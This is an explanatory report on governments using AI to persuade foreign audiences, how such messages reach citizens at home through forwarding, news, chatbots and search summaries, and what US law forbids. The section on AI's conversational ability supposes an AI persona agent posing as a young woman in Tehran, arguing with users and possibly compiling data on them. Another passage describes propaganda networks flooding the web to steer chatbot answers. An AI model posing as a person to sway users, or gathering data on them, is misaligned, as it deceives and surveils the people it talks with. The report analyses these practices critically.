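|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues, conspiracy beliefs | 2 months | Nearly all |
| Lin's team, US presidential candidates | 1 month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025, British political issues | 1 month | 36 to 42 per cent |
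| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026, British policy issues | 5 to 10 months | About 14 per cent |

In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to an undetectable 0.4. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later. The conspiracy result may have lasted better because the model addressed the particular evidence behind each person's belief, whereas people hear new arguments about candidates and taxes every week. Repeated conversations might sustain an effect, but none of these experiments tested that.

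### What does a label cost?

Labeling a message as AI-written may make it less persuasive, but by less than naming the government behind it would. The evidence on AI labels is fairly reassuring for a government that wants to be honest. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a July 2024 experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written argument for one of four policies. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human policy expert had, and the rest were told nothing about the author.

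The arguments moved people by 9.74 points on average. Those who saw the AI label moved about as far as those who saw no label, and 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95 per cent confidence interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 points more). Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, so inattention doesn't explain the result. Older participants, however, responded less well to the AI label than to the human one.

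The researchers deliberately chose policies that few people feel strongly about, such as paying college athletes, and described the AI flatteringly as an "expert AI model". Public attitudes to AI may also have changed since 2024. But the conversation experiments support the same conclusion. Costello's participants knew they were talking to an AI, and Lin's also knew that it would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025). People in both experiments still changed their minds. Labelling AI content therefore gives people information they are entitled to but does little to protect them from persuasion.

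The Debrief reported an experiment in which disclosing AI involvement made correct information seem less credible and misinformation seem more credible. Credibility ratings are a poor guide to whether a message changes people's opinions, but if the pattern holds up, labeling AI use would hurt honest senders most.

None of these experiments told people that a government, let alone a foreign one, had written the message. The results on machine labels therefore don't show that a message marked "paid for by the United States government" would persuade as well as an unmarked one. Readers know that a government usually has a stake in what it says about its rivals, whereas an AI or an unnamed policy expert has no obvious stake in whether colleges pay their athletes.

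The closest evidence suggests that people's distrust of a source weakens its message. In the 2026 study *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive in correcting people's misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased. Costello's conversations also worked better on people with more trust in institutions. The marketing experts who reviewed the State Department's work against Islamic State worried that the department's seal would weaken its messages too. How much a foreign government's name weakens a message probably varies a great deal with the country and the subject.

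An embassy could measure how its name affects a message's persuasiveness without deceiving the public. It could recruit volunteers, show them the same checked message with and without the name, and explain the test afterwards. The reason for naming the sender is to let readers take its interests into account. If the name made the message much less persuasive, that would be because readers had done so, but the result would still tempt officials to hide the name.

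### Why reach can matter more

A message's effect on a whole population depends on how many people it reaches as well as how far it moves each of them:

*average shift = share of people reached × shift among those reached*

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government wants to influence a country of 1,000,000 people. It could reach 1 per cent of them with a chatbot conversation that moves them 10 points, or 30 per cent with a post that moves them 1 point.

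| Illustrative case | People reached | Shift for each | Average shift | Average if 40% of the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 10,000 | 10 points | 0.1 points | 0.04 points |
| Post | 300,000 | 1 point | 0.3 points | 0.12 points |

The post has three times the conversation's effect on the population, even though the conversation is ten times as persuasive per person. The chatbot would have to attract 30,000 people to match the post. The post's effect might fade faster, but it would have to shrink by almost 87 per cent to fall to the 0.04 points that remain from the conversation.

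Ben Tappin argues in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* (2025) that getting a message in front of more people usually achieves more than making it more persuasive. The most widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, but a very good message is rarely tens of times as persuasive as an average one.

Campaigns have found it hard to start conversations. Tadepalli describes one that used an AI chatbot to text voters before the 2026 American midterm elections. Only 1.7 per cent replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. The conversations in the experiments took only about ten minutes, so the share of voters who had a comparable one was probably between 0.2 and 1.7 per cent. The illustration's 1 per cent is within that range, and the voters Tadepalli describes were hearing from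 a campaign in their own country.

Tadepalli also argues that if AI persuasion worked, it should have shown up in the election results. Republicans did about 90 per cent of the spending on AI-generated advertisements, yet the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This isn't strong evidence, and it is less informative than the low reply rate, because polls go wrong for many reasons and the advertisements might have prevented a worse defeat.

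Paying to reach an audience also reduces the savings from AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods. That saving is useful, but much smaller than the low cost of generating text would suggest.

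The average effect may not matter to a government that only wants to persuade a few hundred soldiers to surrender, or a few thousand people not to drink bleach. A long conversation with each of them could be worth the trouble. The calculation also counts people as "reached" only if they took in the post, so the views that the Pentagon-linked news sites apparently bought may not count.

### From paid volunteers to a distrustful public

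The main experiments recruited Americans, Britons, Canadians and Poles, mostly to discuss politics in their own countries. A woman in Manila who comes across an American message about China hasn't agreed to take part in a study. She may remember the anti-vaccine campaign, and she can hear the Chinese government's version the same day. The model may also write less well in Tagalog than in English.

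The models did well with people who disagreed with them, but this doesn't show that they would persuade hostile audiences who distrust the source of a message. In the 2026 experiments, 48 per cent of those who initially opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI. But a British volunteer who opposes a policy has no particular reason to think that the chatbot works for a foreign power. Even the people in Costello's study who had very little trust in AI were doubting a technology, which is easier to overcome than doubt about a government's motives.

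Trust could also favour human messengers. The debaters and canvassers were strangers to the people they tried to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI may not have the same advantage over persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. For example, a short message from a local doctor might persuade her patients more than a longer AI-written message sent to everyone.

The experiments are most relevant to people who come to a chatbot by choice. Someone who visits an embassy's website to ask whether sanctions caused the bread shortage is willing to read the answer, much like a volunteer in a study. A factual, well-checked chatbot could well change that person's mind, even if it is labeled as a machine. Such visitors will be few, and the most hostile citizens are unlikely to be among them. For posts and articles aimed at everyone else, a ministry can reasonably expect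 AI-written text to persuade about as well as competent human writing, which was not very persuasive in most of the earlier campaigns that were measured.

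## How do messages meant for foreigners reach citizens at home?

Much of the spread of messages from foreign audiences to citizens at home predates generative AI. Readers and news outlets pass the messages on, and AI systems now repeat them. Officials also sometimes apply methods developed for foreigners to the public at home.

### Through readers and the news

Anyone at home can open a public website meant for foreigners. Biddle found that La Tilde, the Pentagon's site for Latin American readers, has an English edition, and more than 40 million people in the United States speak Spanish at home. Emigrants also follow the news from the countries they left, and relatives forward posts to them. A Filipino American could easily have received the U.S. military's posts against Chinese vaccines from a cousin in Manila, although nobody has traced such a case.

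Journalists can carry a message further than relatives can. In 2005 the US military secretly paid Iraqi newspapers to print articles written by its troops. Lincoln Group, a Washington contractor, helped translate and place them, and its Iraqi staff or subcontractors sometimes posed as freelance reporters or advertising executives, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Military Covertly Pays to Run Stories in Iraqi Press* (2005). The articles were basically factual but one-sided. Some papers ran them as ordinary news and others marked them as advertising, but none mentioned the military.

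Several officials told the newspaper that the Pentagon ran the programme knowing that foreign coverage "bleeds" into Western media and influences American outlets. For instance, an American correspondent who quoted the Baghdad press might have presented a US soldier's view as Iraqi opinion. The case is good evidence that officials accepted this risk, but it doesn't show how often this happened, because the newspaper did not identify any American story that drew on a planted one.

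The Pentagon's response was mild. Its inspector general concluded that the programme had broken no laws or rules on psychological operations (JURIST, *DOD Iraq propaganda program legal*, 2006). Senator John Warner, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the articles should have carried notices identifying them as paid advertisements (Hendren, *Congress Probes U.S. Efforts to Sway Iraq Media*, 2005). One former Lincoln Group employee thought the programme had no effect because "Every Iraqi can read right through it" (Newswatch, *Planted PR Stories Not News to US Military*, 2005).

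The company then won another contract, worth about $6.2 million a year, to monitor news outlets and write talking points and speeches for American forces in Iraq. The aim stated in the contract documents was to "build support" among Iraqi, Arab, international and US audiences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firm That Planted Stories Gets Deal*. This work was more open than planting articles, but its intended audience now included Americans.

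### Through chatbots and search engines

Many people now ask chatbots about foreign affairs or read the AI summaries above their search results. These tools often search the web, select a few pages that match the question and write an answer from them. A page written for readers in Bogotá can therefore supply the answer to a question asked in Boston. Models also learn from text that developers collected earlier, and they may repeat claims from it without linking to the source.

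On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably AI-generated, that falsely accused Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Researchers linked it to Storm-1516, a Russian group that has long made fake whistleblower videos. The video had more than 850,000 views within a day, before X suspended the account.

The next morning Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention it. Jessica Brandt recounts the episode in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S. Midterms* and attributes such failures to "data voids", subjects on which no reliable information exists yet. She thinks Storm-1516 may have benefited from the chatbots without targeting them.

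The view count may overstate how many people saw the video. Four days before the video appeared, Bloomberg reported that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the views of other fake posts about Democratic candidates (cited in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos*, 2026). The chatbots' answers are a separate problem, because a person who asks a chatbot a question is real and paying attention.

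Chatbots do much better with older falsehoods. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported a test in which NPR and NewsGuard used 30 questions based on false Chinese, Iranian and Russian stories. Six chatbots failed to challenge the story in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7 per cent. Four search engines failed on 18 of 120 first pages, or 15 per cent, and the AI summaries above the results failed more often than the links below them. Google disputed the method and called the queries "rare". These figures come from *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

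The stories in that test dated from December 2025 to July 2026, so there had been time to rebut many of them. Abu-Fadel also describes a study by Morgan Wack and other researchers, in which models rejected false stories 93 per cent of the time if a certified fact-checker had addressed them and 76 per cent if none had. Both results fit Brandt's explanation of the Talarico case.

Some propagandists deliberately write for machines. Lawfare describes the Pravda network, a Moscow-based group of about 150 sites that published tens of thousands of articles a week to dominate search engines and influence AI models. When NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots in March 2025, they repeated the network's false claims as fact a third of the time. Decode39 reports that the network had nearly 300 sites by 2026, and that Anthropic's Claude cited Iranian state-affiliated media in one of NewsGuard's tests.

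A democracy's own material could reach its citizens by the same route, sometimes more easily. The articles on Entorno Diario, one of the Pentagon-linked sites, were mostly accurate, so a chatbot that checks facts would be unlikely to reject them. The site discloses its funding on a separate page, which the chatbot may never retrieve. Grok assessed the site's claims without mentioning who paid for them. If an American asks a chatbot why a Chinese company is late in building a hospital in Bogotá, and few other pages discuss the subject in English, the answer may present the US government's slant as neutral background.

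NewsGuard and NPR tested chatbots on falsehoods from China, Iran and Russia, so their figures don't show how often chatbots repeat American or Israeli government material. But the firm that created a fake think tank, the Hanover Institute, for the Israeli government seems to have tried to get chatbots to repeat such material, and Israelis use chatbots too.

### Through the government's own methods

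Staff who learn to study and influence foreign populations may use the same techniques at home, particularly in an emergency. Canada is an unusually well-documented example because its military investigated itself several times. Generative AI doesn't appear in the published accounts.

On 8 April 2020, the Canadian Joint Operations Command issued an information operations plan for Operation Laser, the military's support to civil authorities during the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudreau (2022), in *The Rise and Fall of Military Strategic Communications at National Defence 2015-2021*, writes that the plan read like a template for the war in Afghanistan. It told units to "conduct village assessments", engage religious leaders and be ready to send out vehicles with loudspeakers. It aimed to deter Canadians from civil disobedience, maintain order and reinforce compliance with measures against the virus.

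The plan also told units to help counter false information regardless of its "provenance or intent". That would have included a rumour that a Canadian shared in good faith, as well as falsehoods spread by a hostile state.

General Jonathan Vance, then chief of the defence staff, cancelled the plan verbally when he learned of it. Some activities continued for another six months, until he issued a written order, CBC News reported in April 2026. Daniel Gosselin, a retired major-general who investigated the campaign, found that the government had not asked for it and the cabinet had not authorised it. One rear admiral had called the operation "a learning opportunity for all of us". Commanders believed they didn't need approval from above, according to *Military leaders saw pandemic as unique opportunity to test propaganda techniques*.

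Soldiers also collected information about Canadians from social media, and Boudreau notes that one team took an interest in the Black Lives Matter movement. Three units broke the rules on intelligence gathering between March and July 2020, according to an internal report that CBC News obtained more than four years after requesting it. Some soldiers used their own accounts and home computers. CBC News reported in *Military reprimanded soldiers who raised concerns about monitoring Canadians online during COVID-19* (2026) that the military reprimanded soldiers who raised concerns about the order to monitor Canadians.

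The forged letter about wolves came from a military training exercise that went wrong. In September 2020, army reservists in Nova Scotia were practising with loudspeakers by playing howling sounds. To make the exercise more realistic, someone wrote a letter in the name of the provincial Department of Lands and Forestry, warning that grey wolves released in August had moved into the Annapolis Valley. According to VICE, the letter carried a forged logo and the name and contact details of a real government employee.

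Nothing on the letter identified it as part of an exercise. Boudreau says a soldier believed it, photographed it and sent the picture to his spouse, who shared it with friends. Copies also turned up in residents' mailboxes, Global News reported, and the province had to announce that the letter was fake. The defence minister paused this kind of training while the military investigated (VICE). The investigators blamed incompetence and soldiers acting without authorisation, according to the Ottawa Citizen.

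Canada's military was also teaching influence techniques to the people whose main job was to inform Canadians. Boudreau writes that its public affairs branch spent more than a million dollars training about 40 people, most of them public affairs officers, in audience analysis and behaviour change. In June 2021 the acting chief of the defence staff and the deputy minister judged the wider programme "incompatible" with government communications policy. They wrote that "sometimes insular mindsets" had eroded public confidence in the forces.

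According to VICE, conspiracy theorists later cited the pandemic plan as evidence that the government had conspired about COVID-19, so a plan meant partly to counter misinformation contributed to it. Monitoring also remains an issue. In November 2026, Canada's intelligence watchdog found that the military may lawfully collect public information online for intelligence purposes, but that its policy doesn't sufficiently address the risk to Canadians' privacy (Bronskill (2026), in *Spy watchdog flags privacy risk from military's online intelligence activities*).

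### Synthetic images from official accounts

Some governments now openly address their own citizens with synthetic media. In March 2025 the White House's account on X posted an AI-made cartoon of a real woman weeping as an immigration officer arrested her. That June the Department of Homeland Security promoted a detention centre in the Florida Everglades with an AI picture of alligators in immigration officers' caps. In its list of AI tools, released in January 2026, the department included Google's and Adobe's generators for use in public affairs work.

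In autumn 2025 President Trump posted an AI-generated video mocking Democratic leaders, which critics called racist, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. It showed Senator Chuck Schumer saying, in a fake voice, things he had never said. Vice President JD Vance said the president was joking. Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, replied with AI videos of a cartoonish Vance.

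The most troubling example is an altered photograph of an arrest. In January 2026 police arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, after a protest at a church in Minnesota. Kristi Noem, then Secretary of Homeland Security, posted a picture of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong looked composed. The White House then posted a version altered to show her sobbing, which looked like an ordinary photograph, and did not disclose the change. When people objected, Kaelan Dorr, a White House communications official, answered that "The memes will continue."

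That defence is reasonable for the alligator picture, which nobody could mistake for a photograph. It doesn't work for the arrest picture, because viewers had no way of recognising the joke, and the person it humiliated was being prosecuted by the same government. A rule that only required governments to sign their messages would have allowed the arrest picture, because viewers knew it came from the White House, even though they didn't know it was false.

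There is no sign that these offices borrowed anything from the military's foreign influence work, and they had little need to, since anyone can buy an image generator. Political parties use them too. In March 2026, the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released an advertisement with a computer-altered Talarico, according to Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026). Texans were shown that advertisement before the Russia-linked video appeared.

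### What generative AI changes

Most obviously, generative AI increases the number of articles and posts, which gives search engines and chatbots more to find and readers more to forward. It also changes translation, since the Lincoln Group needed people to translate soldiers' articles into Arabic, but a model can translate a whole site into English for almost nothing. An office may want an English edition simply because real news sites have them, and any English speaker can then read material meant for Colombians.

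AI's ability to hold a conversation is a bigger change. A radio message reaches whoever is in range, but an AI persona can answer anyone who writes to it. An agent that poses as a young woman in Tehran and argues with supporters of the Iranian government may receive a reply from a student in Los Angeles who writes in Persian, follows Iranian politics and uses a pseudonym. Unless its designers have told it to stop, the agent will argue with the student too, for as long as she likes.

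The agent can't reliably tell that she is American. Her language doesn't reveal her nationality, and many profiles give no location. Even a known location wouldn't settle the question, since an American may live in Beirut and an Iranian in Ohio. The agent could ask her, but she may lie. It could infer her nationality from her friends and old posts, but then a military system would be compiling information about an American in order to avoid influencing her. The Canadian watchdog's concern about privacy would apply to that search even if the agent never messaged her again.

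Special Operations Command's assurance to Biddle that it doesn't target Americans wouldn't protect her, because nobody had aimed at her in the first place.

### Is spillover small, useful or easy to prevent?

It is unclear how many citizens see messages meant for foreigners, because view counts, bought or not, don't show which countries the viewers were in. Defenders of foreign messaging can argue that very few citizens see it, citing DiResta's count of only about 2,400 views for Entorno Diario's English-language counterpart. But if 1 per cent of the whole network's 67 million views came from the United States, that would be 670,000 views. The true share could be far lower or higher.

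Canadian investigators established which units broke the rules, but neither they nor DiResta measured whether messages aimed at foreigners changed citizens' opinions at home. Measuring what share of viewers were at home would be much easier. Website owners can usually see which countries their visitors connect from, and advertising platforms report where they showed an advertisement. An office that says spillover is small could publish those figures.

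Another defence is that citizens benefit from seeing what their government tells foreigners, because they pay for it and can't object to a falsehood they have never read. This is a strong argument for letting Americans read embassy statements or listen to Voice of America. It fails for a site whose readers don't realise who funds it, because they learn nothing about their government from an article they take for independent journalism. Iraqis and Americans both learned about the Lincoln Group's articles from a newspaper investigation.

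Location filters are the usual technical safeguard. An advertiser can show a post only in Lebanon, and a website can refuse connections from American IP addresses. These measures are inexpensive and probably reduce exposure at home. But someone in Beirut can still forward the post to a brother in Michigan, and Americans can get past the website's filter with a virtual private network, which makes a connection appear to come from another country.

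Filters that block Americans can also make a site harder for foreign readers to find. Google's crawler, the software that collects pages for its search engine, mostly connects from American addresses, so a site that blocked them all would largely disappear from Google, even for readers abroad. If the operators make an exception for the crawler, Google can index the articles, and its AI summaries can repeat them to Americans who can't open the site. No filter would have helped with the Canadian plan, because it was meant to reach Canadians.

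## What does United States law forbid?

The Smith-Mundt Act of 1948 has only ever covered the State Department and the agencies that took over its information work, and most of it is still in force. Many Americans wrongly believe that it stopped their whole government from aiming propaganda at them until President Obama repealed it. Clauses in spending laws and separate defence and intelligence statutes bind the rest of the government. Most of these rules depend on whom officials meant to influence, and very few protect readers abroad.

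### How the Smith-Mundt Act became a ban

Congress passed the Smith-Mundt Act to authorise information programmes, including Voice of America, that would answer Soviet propaganda. Under the original text, journalists and members of Congress could examine the material on request. In a law review article, *Apple Pie Propaganda?*, Sager (2015) acknowledges that this text did not explicitly ban distribution at home, but argues that a ban existed in practice. Many members of Congress suspected the State Department of employing communists and were unlikely to have wanted it to address Americans. In 1965 Congress passed a special resolution to let Americans watch a government film about President Kennedy, and specified that the resolution set no precedent.

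Matt Armstrong, who has studied the Act for more than a decade, gives a more mundane explanation for the words "by request" in *DHS, Social Media, & the Smith-Mundt Act*, a post on his blog, MountainRunner. An early draft would have made the State Department translate all its material into English within 15 days, and the phrase spared it the expense. He may well be right. But the Kennedy resolution suggests that by 1965 Congress was treating the Act as a ban, whatever its drafters had intended.

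The ban became explicit in 1972. Senator James Buckley wanted a New York television station to show *Czechoslovakia 1968*, a film by the US Information Agency (USIA), which had taken over the State Department's information work in 1953. The acting attorney general thought the Act allowed this. Senator J. William Fulbright disagreed, and persuaded Congress to ban distribution of the agency's material in the United States. Journalists, scholars and members of Congress could still examine it. In 1985 Senator Edward Zorinsky added a ban on using the agency's money to influence American public opinion.

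Armstrong doubts that either senator was mainly trying to protect the public. Fulbright wanted to close Voice of America and its sister stations, which he said belonged in the "graveyard of Cold War relics". Zorinsky was angry about nepotism at the USIA and about the public money its director had spent on a home security system. Their amendments still affected the public. A federal appeals court later rejected a Freedom of Information Act request for USIA material, so Americans could not obtain copies of material their taxes had funded. From 1990, Congress let the National Archives release material after 12 years.

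The ban was also hard to enforce. Sager notes that the Act contained no penalties and that Americans could easily access the broadcasts. But some officials applied it too broadly. Armstrong recalls that NATO's television channel once asked for a Voice of America film and did not get it, because an American might have seen it.

In 2012 Representatives Mac Thornberry, a Republican, and Adam Smith, a Democrat, proposed lifting the ban. Congress included their Smith-Mundt Modernization Act in the annual defence bill, which Obama signed in January 2013. The change took effect that July.

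### What the Act forbids today

The current rule on American audiences, section 1461-1a of Title 22 of the U.S. Code, has three clauses.

Clause (a) bars the State Department and the Broadcasting Board of Governors, now called the US Agency for Global Media (USAGM), from using their funds "to influence public opinion in the United States". The ban covers only programmes run under the Smith-Mundt Act and three broadcasting laws. Both agencies may still tell the press, the public or Congress about their work and make the programmes available, "in accordance with other applicable law".

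Clause (b) allows the agencies to use any medium, even if Americans see or are likely to see the material. They may also distribute the material in the United States "when appropriate", unless they prepared it before the 2013 change took effect.

Under clause (c), the section applies only to the State Department and the broadcasting agency, and "to no other department or agency of the Federal Government".

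A neighbouring section, 1461, provides money for information "intended for foreign audiences abroad" and lets the agencies supply it to people in the United States who ask. Sager considers this "upon request" condition weak. The State Department could not play its programmes over a loudspeaker in an American town square, but a resident could request a programme and play it there without mentioning who made it. The broadcasting agency's regulations even treat a visit to its website as a request.

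Sager also argues that the exceptions in clause (a) remove almost all of the bar on influencing Americans, because the agencies influence people by making programmes available. This seems to go too far, since the exception clearly lets the agencies put a broadcast where Americans can find it but may not let them pay to show it to voters in Ohio.

The broadcasting agency reads the law in this narrower way. Internal guidelines from USAGM (2019) accept "incidental exposure" of Americans but forbid staff to target them. Staff who pay to promote a Facebook post must exclude the United States from its audience. News apps in the American app store must keep pop-up alerts off unless the user asks for them. If a platform offers no way to exclude American users, staff may not use it until the agency has reviewed it. Staff who break the rules can lose their jobs.

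These are sensible rules, and most would work just as well for AI-written articles. But the agency wrote them for itself and checks its own compliance, so they offer little protection if its leaders decide to ignore them.

### Was the 2012 change a mistake?

The American Civil Liberties Union supported the amendment while Congress was considering it. The ACLU called the old ban "highly paternalistic" because it stopped Americans from seeing their own government's communications, and thought people could take such material "with a sufficient grain of salt". It also pointed out that other agencies, such as the Department of Energy, regularly publicised their work to Americans. But the ACLU wanted the material labelled as government communication. It also wanted stronger safeguards for impartiality at the State Department, which did not have Voice of America's rules on sourcing and balance.

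Sager agrees that access usefully lets journalists and researchers check what the government tells foreigners. But he thinks Congress "changed too much too quickly" by lifting the ban without requiring attribution. An American broadcaster can air a government programme as its own, and viewers or listeners will probably take it for independent journalism. Sager worries less about falsehoods than about accurate stories chosen to favour the government's position, which is how the Pentagon-linked site Entorno Diario worked.

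The ACLU and Sager therefore disagree less than the public argument over "repeal" suggests. Both want Americans to be able to see what their government says abroad, and both want that material labeled. Congress provided only the access. Leaving out the label was a mistake, because it would take little effort and would answer most of Sager's objection. Restoring the ban would not correct this, because Americans would lose access again.

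The sponsors disagreed about the amendment's purpose. According to Sager, Thornberry presented it mainly as a way to fight terrorism and Smith as a transparency measure. Armstrong thinks its main purpose was in clause (c), which was meant to stop Pentagon lawyers from citing the Act as a reason not to do things.

### Why the Act does not bind the Pentagon

Those lawyers had relied on a weak argument. In MountainRunner's *No, the Smith-Mundt Act does not apply to the Defense Department* (2023), Armstrong quotes an August 2006 memo by a department lawyer. The lawyer conceded that the Act was addressed to the USIA and the State Department, but listed it first among three restrictions on influencing Americans because it showed Congress's "strong aversion" to the practice. Armstrong replies that a law naming particular agencies does not cover others just because Congress disliked a practice. The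 Act is in the foreign relations part of the code, and the military operates under other parts. He is right about the text, and clause (c) now settles the matter.

The same memo contains a better argument, which Armstrong accepts. A federal agency may do only what Congress has authorised and funded. Congress has funded military information operations abroad but, the lawyer wrote, had never authorised or funded any aimed at Americans. The Pentagon therefore lacks the authority to run operations aimed at Americans, even without the Smith-Mundt Act.

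### Spending riders and covert propaganda

The broadest rule is the publicity or propaganda rider, a clause that Congress attaches to spending laws year after year. The government-wide version bars agencies and their contractors from spending money on domestic publicity or propaganda that Congress has not authorised. Congress has never defined "propaganda" for this purpose. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, applies the rider to material that glorifies the agency behind it, purely partisan material, and covert propaganda.

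Under the GAO's test, an agency commits covert propaganda if its intended audience cannot tell that it is the source. In a 1987 case described by Sager, the State Department paid outside consultants to write opinion articles supporting its policy in Central America, which the consultants submitted to newspapers under their own names. The GAO found a violation because readers would think the articles came from independent authors. Consultants who had properly disclosed the arrangement did not break the rule.

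A government agency must disclose its role to the audience, not just to the middleman. In 2005 the GAO examined video news stories that the White House drug policy office had sent to television stations. The stations may have known who made them, but the stories reached more than 22 million households without identifying their source. The drug policy office argued that Congress had authorised it to work with the news media. The GAO rejected this argument because that authority did not include permission to hide the source.

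That ruling also weakens one of Sager's fears, that the 2013 change might count as permission for the State Department to spread covert propaganda. The change lets the department share its programmes only "in accordance with other applicable law", which would include the rider.

The GAO has applied the same reasoning to social media. In 2015 it found that the Environmental Protection Agency had broken the rider by writing a message about clean water for supporters to post from their own accounts. The supporters knew that the agency had written the message, but the people who read their posts did not. An embassy that gave an American influencer an AI-written script without requiring disclosure would create the same problem. If the influencer and the audience were in Colombia, the rider would probably not apply, because it concerns propaganda within the United States.

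Enforcement is weak. Sager reports that the GAO requires evidence strong enough to remove any legitimate doubt, and that agencies it found in violation only had to report the violation to the president and Congress. The executive branch may also disagree with the GAO. After the drug office case, the Justice Department maintained that agencies could distribute purely factual video stories without naming the source. Congress responded with a separate clause, repeated in later spending laws, that requires a clear notice in any prepackaged news story an agency intends for distribution in the United States.

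The GAO's test also depends little on whether a message is true. The White House's altered arrest photograph was false, but it was not covert propaganda, because it came from an official account.

### Military and intelligence law

The Defense Department has its own permanent version of the rider. Section 2241a of Title 10, which Congress added in 2009, bars the department from spending money on publicity or propaganda within the United States unless a law specifically authorises it.

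That same year, the GAO investigated the Pentagon's briefings for retired officers who appeared on television as independent military analysts. The officers got special access, and many repeated the department's arguments on air. The GAO found no violation, because it had no evidence that the Pentagon had paid them for favourable comments or concealed its contacts with them. An agency can evidently do a great deal to shape domestic news coverage without breaking the rules against covert propaganda.

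Section 397 of Title 10 deals more directly with spillover. It requires the defence secretary to appoint a principal adviser on information operations, whose duties include supervising a process to reduce the risk that Americans will see information intended only for foreign audiences, and setting standards for when the military acknowledges its operations. This is the only one of the military rules that covers exposure regardless of the sender's intent. But it doesn't limit how many Americans may be exposed or require the Pentagon to publish figures.

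Pentagon policy goes somewhat further on intent. The department's 2013 directive on information operations prohibits directing them at Americans or using them to manipulate opinion in the United States. But a defence secretary can change the directive without approval from Congress.

Section 3093 of Title 50 governs covert action by intelligence agencies. It defines covert action as an effort to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden. The president must approve each covert action in writing and inform the intelligence committees in Congress. The law forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media". The president can therefore approve an operation aimed at voters in Peru, but not the same operation aimed at voters in Ohio.

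The legal definition of covert action excludes traditional military activities. In 2019 Congress classified secret military operations in the information environment as traditional military activities, even when they take place far from any battlefield. The military's campaign against Chinese vaccines in the Philippines was covert in the ordinary sense, but because of this exclusion it probably did not need the presidential approval that a similar operation by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) would have required. This is a serious gap, because Filipinos were deceived regardless of which agency was responsible, and presidential approval would at least have made one elected person responsible for the decision.

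The next defence act may give the military more of this work. In July 2026 the House adopted an amendment by Representative Kat Cammack that would require a strategy for countering foreign influence in the "cognitive domain", including propaganda and psychological operations. Another of her amendments would require a plan for spreading AI throughout the department. The House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists both, and as summarised there, neither limits the use of AI to influence people. The House passed the bill on 22 July (Bullis, 2026, *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*), but Congress had not finished work on it by early December.

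### Attempts to restore the ban

Several Republicans want to bring back the Smith-Mundt restrictions. Senator Mike Lee introduced the Charlie Kirk Act in September 2025, a week after the conservative activist's assassination. His office's announcement, *Lee Introduces Charlie Kirk Act To Ban Government Funded Propaganda* (2025), describes the bill as a way to stop the federal government from "propagandizing its own citizens". Representative Andy Ogles introduced a House version that December with one cosponsor, according to his office's *Rep. Ogles Co-Leads "Charlie Kirk Act"* (2025).

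Congress lifted the ban on distribution in 2013, but the two agencies still may not use their money to influence American opinion. Lee's claim that Congress took away Americans' protection that year is therefore partly true. Restoring the earlier text would not protect Americans from the whole federal government, because the Act never applied to the Pentagon, the White House or the CIA.

Representative Thomas Massie has tried three times to change the law. In August 2025 he proposed an amendment to the 2026 defence bill. That amendment, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), would have barred the two agencies from making any of their foreign-audience material available in the United States, with no exception for journalists or Congress. Speaker Mike Johnson blocked a vote on it, according to Massie's office's *Rep. Massie Introduces Bill to Protect Americans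 from Federally Funded Propaganda*.

That October Massie introduced a more detailed bill, H.R. 5704, *Repeal the Smith-Mundt Modernization Act of 2013* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025). It would let journalists and members of Congress examine the material on request, but the general public would have to wait 20 years and could then only view it at the National Archives, without copying it. The bill would also require the State Department and the broadcasting agency to use only official platforms when they address foreigners.

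The bill's last provision is its best. It would prohibit the State Department from running fake accounts or unofficial news sites abroad, which current law does not clearly do. The 20-year wait is much harder to defend, because it would keep voters from learning what their government was saying until most of the officials responsible had left. The bill would also remove the current protection for accidental exposure, so government lawyers might tell Voice of America to block American visitors from its website. It would not apply to the Pentagon's sites, including La Tilde, where most of the recent AI-generated material has appeared.

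H.R. 5704 had not moved beyond the House Foreign Affairs Committee by June 2026, according to the tracker Quiver Quantitative's *H.R. 5704*. That month Massie and Representative Eli Crane offered the same text as an amendment to the State Department's spending bill. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8595* (2026) lists the amendment as submitted but not as cleared for a vote. The House passed the spending bill 217 to 209 on 15 July, and the House Democratic Whip's *H.R. 8595* (2026) does not include the amendment among those that members voted on.

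### One article, three senders

Suppose a language model writes an accurate article in Spanish about Chinese boats fishing illegally off Peru, and a reader in Lima forwards it to her cousin in Toledo, Ohio. Whether anyone has broken the law depends on who published the article and what they intended.

| Publisher | Main rules | Is the cousin's exposure lawful? | What would break the rules | Who could act |
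|---|---|---|---|---|
| US embassy, on its own website | Smith-Mundt Act and spending riders | Yes | Promoting the article to influence readers in Ohio | State Department inspector general, GAO, Congress |
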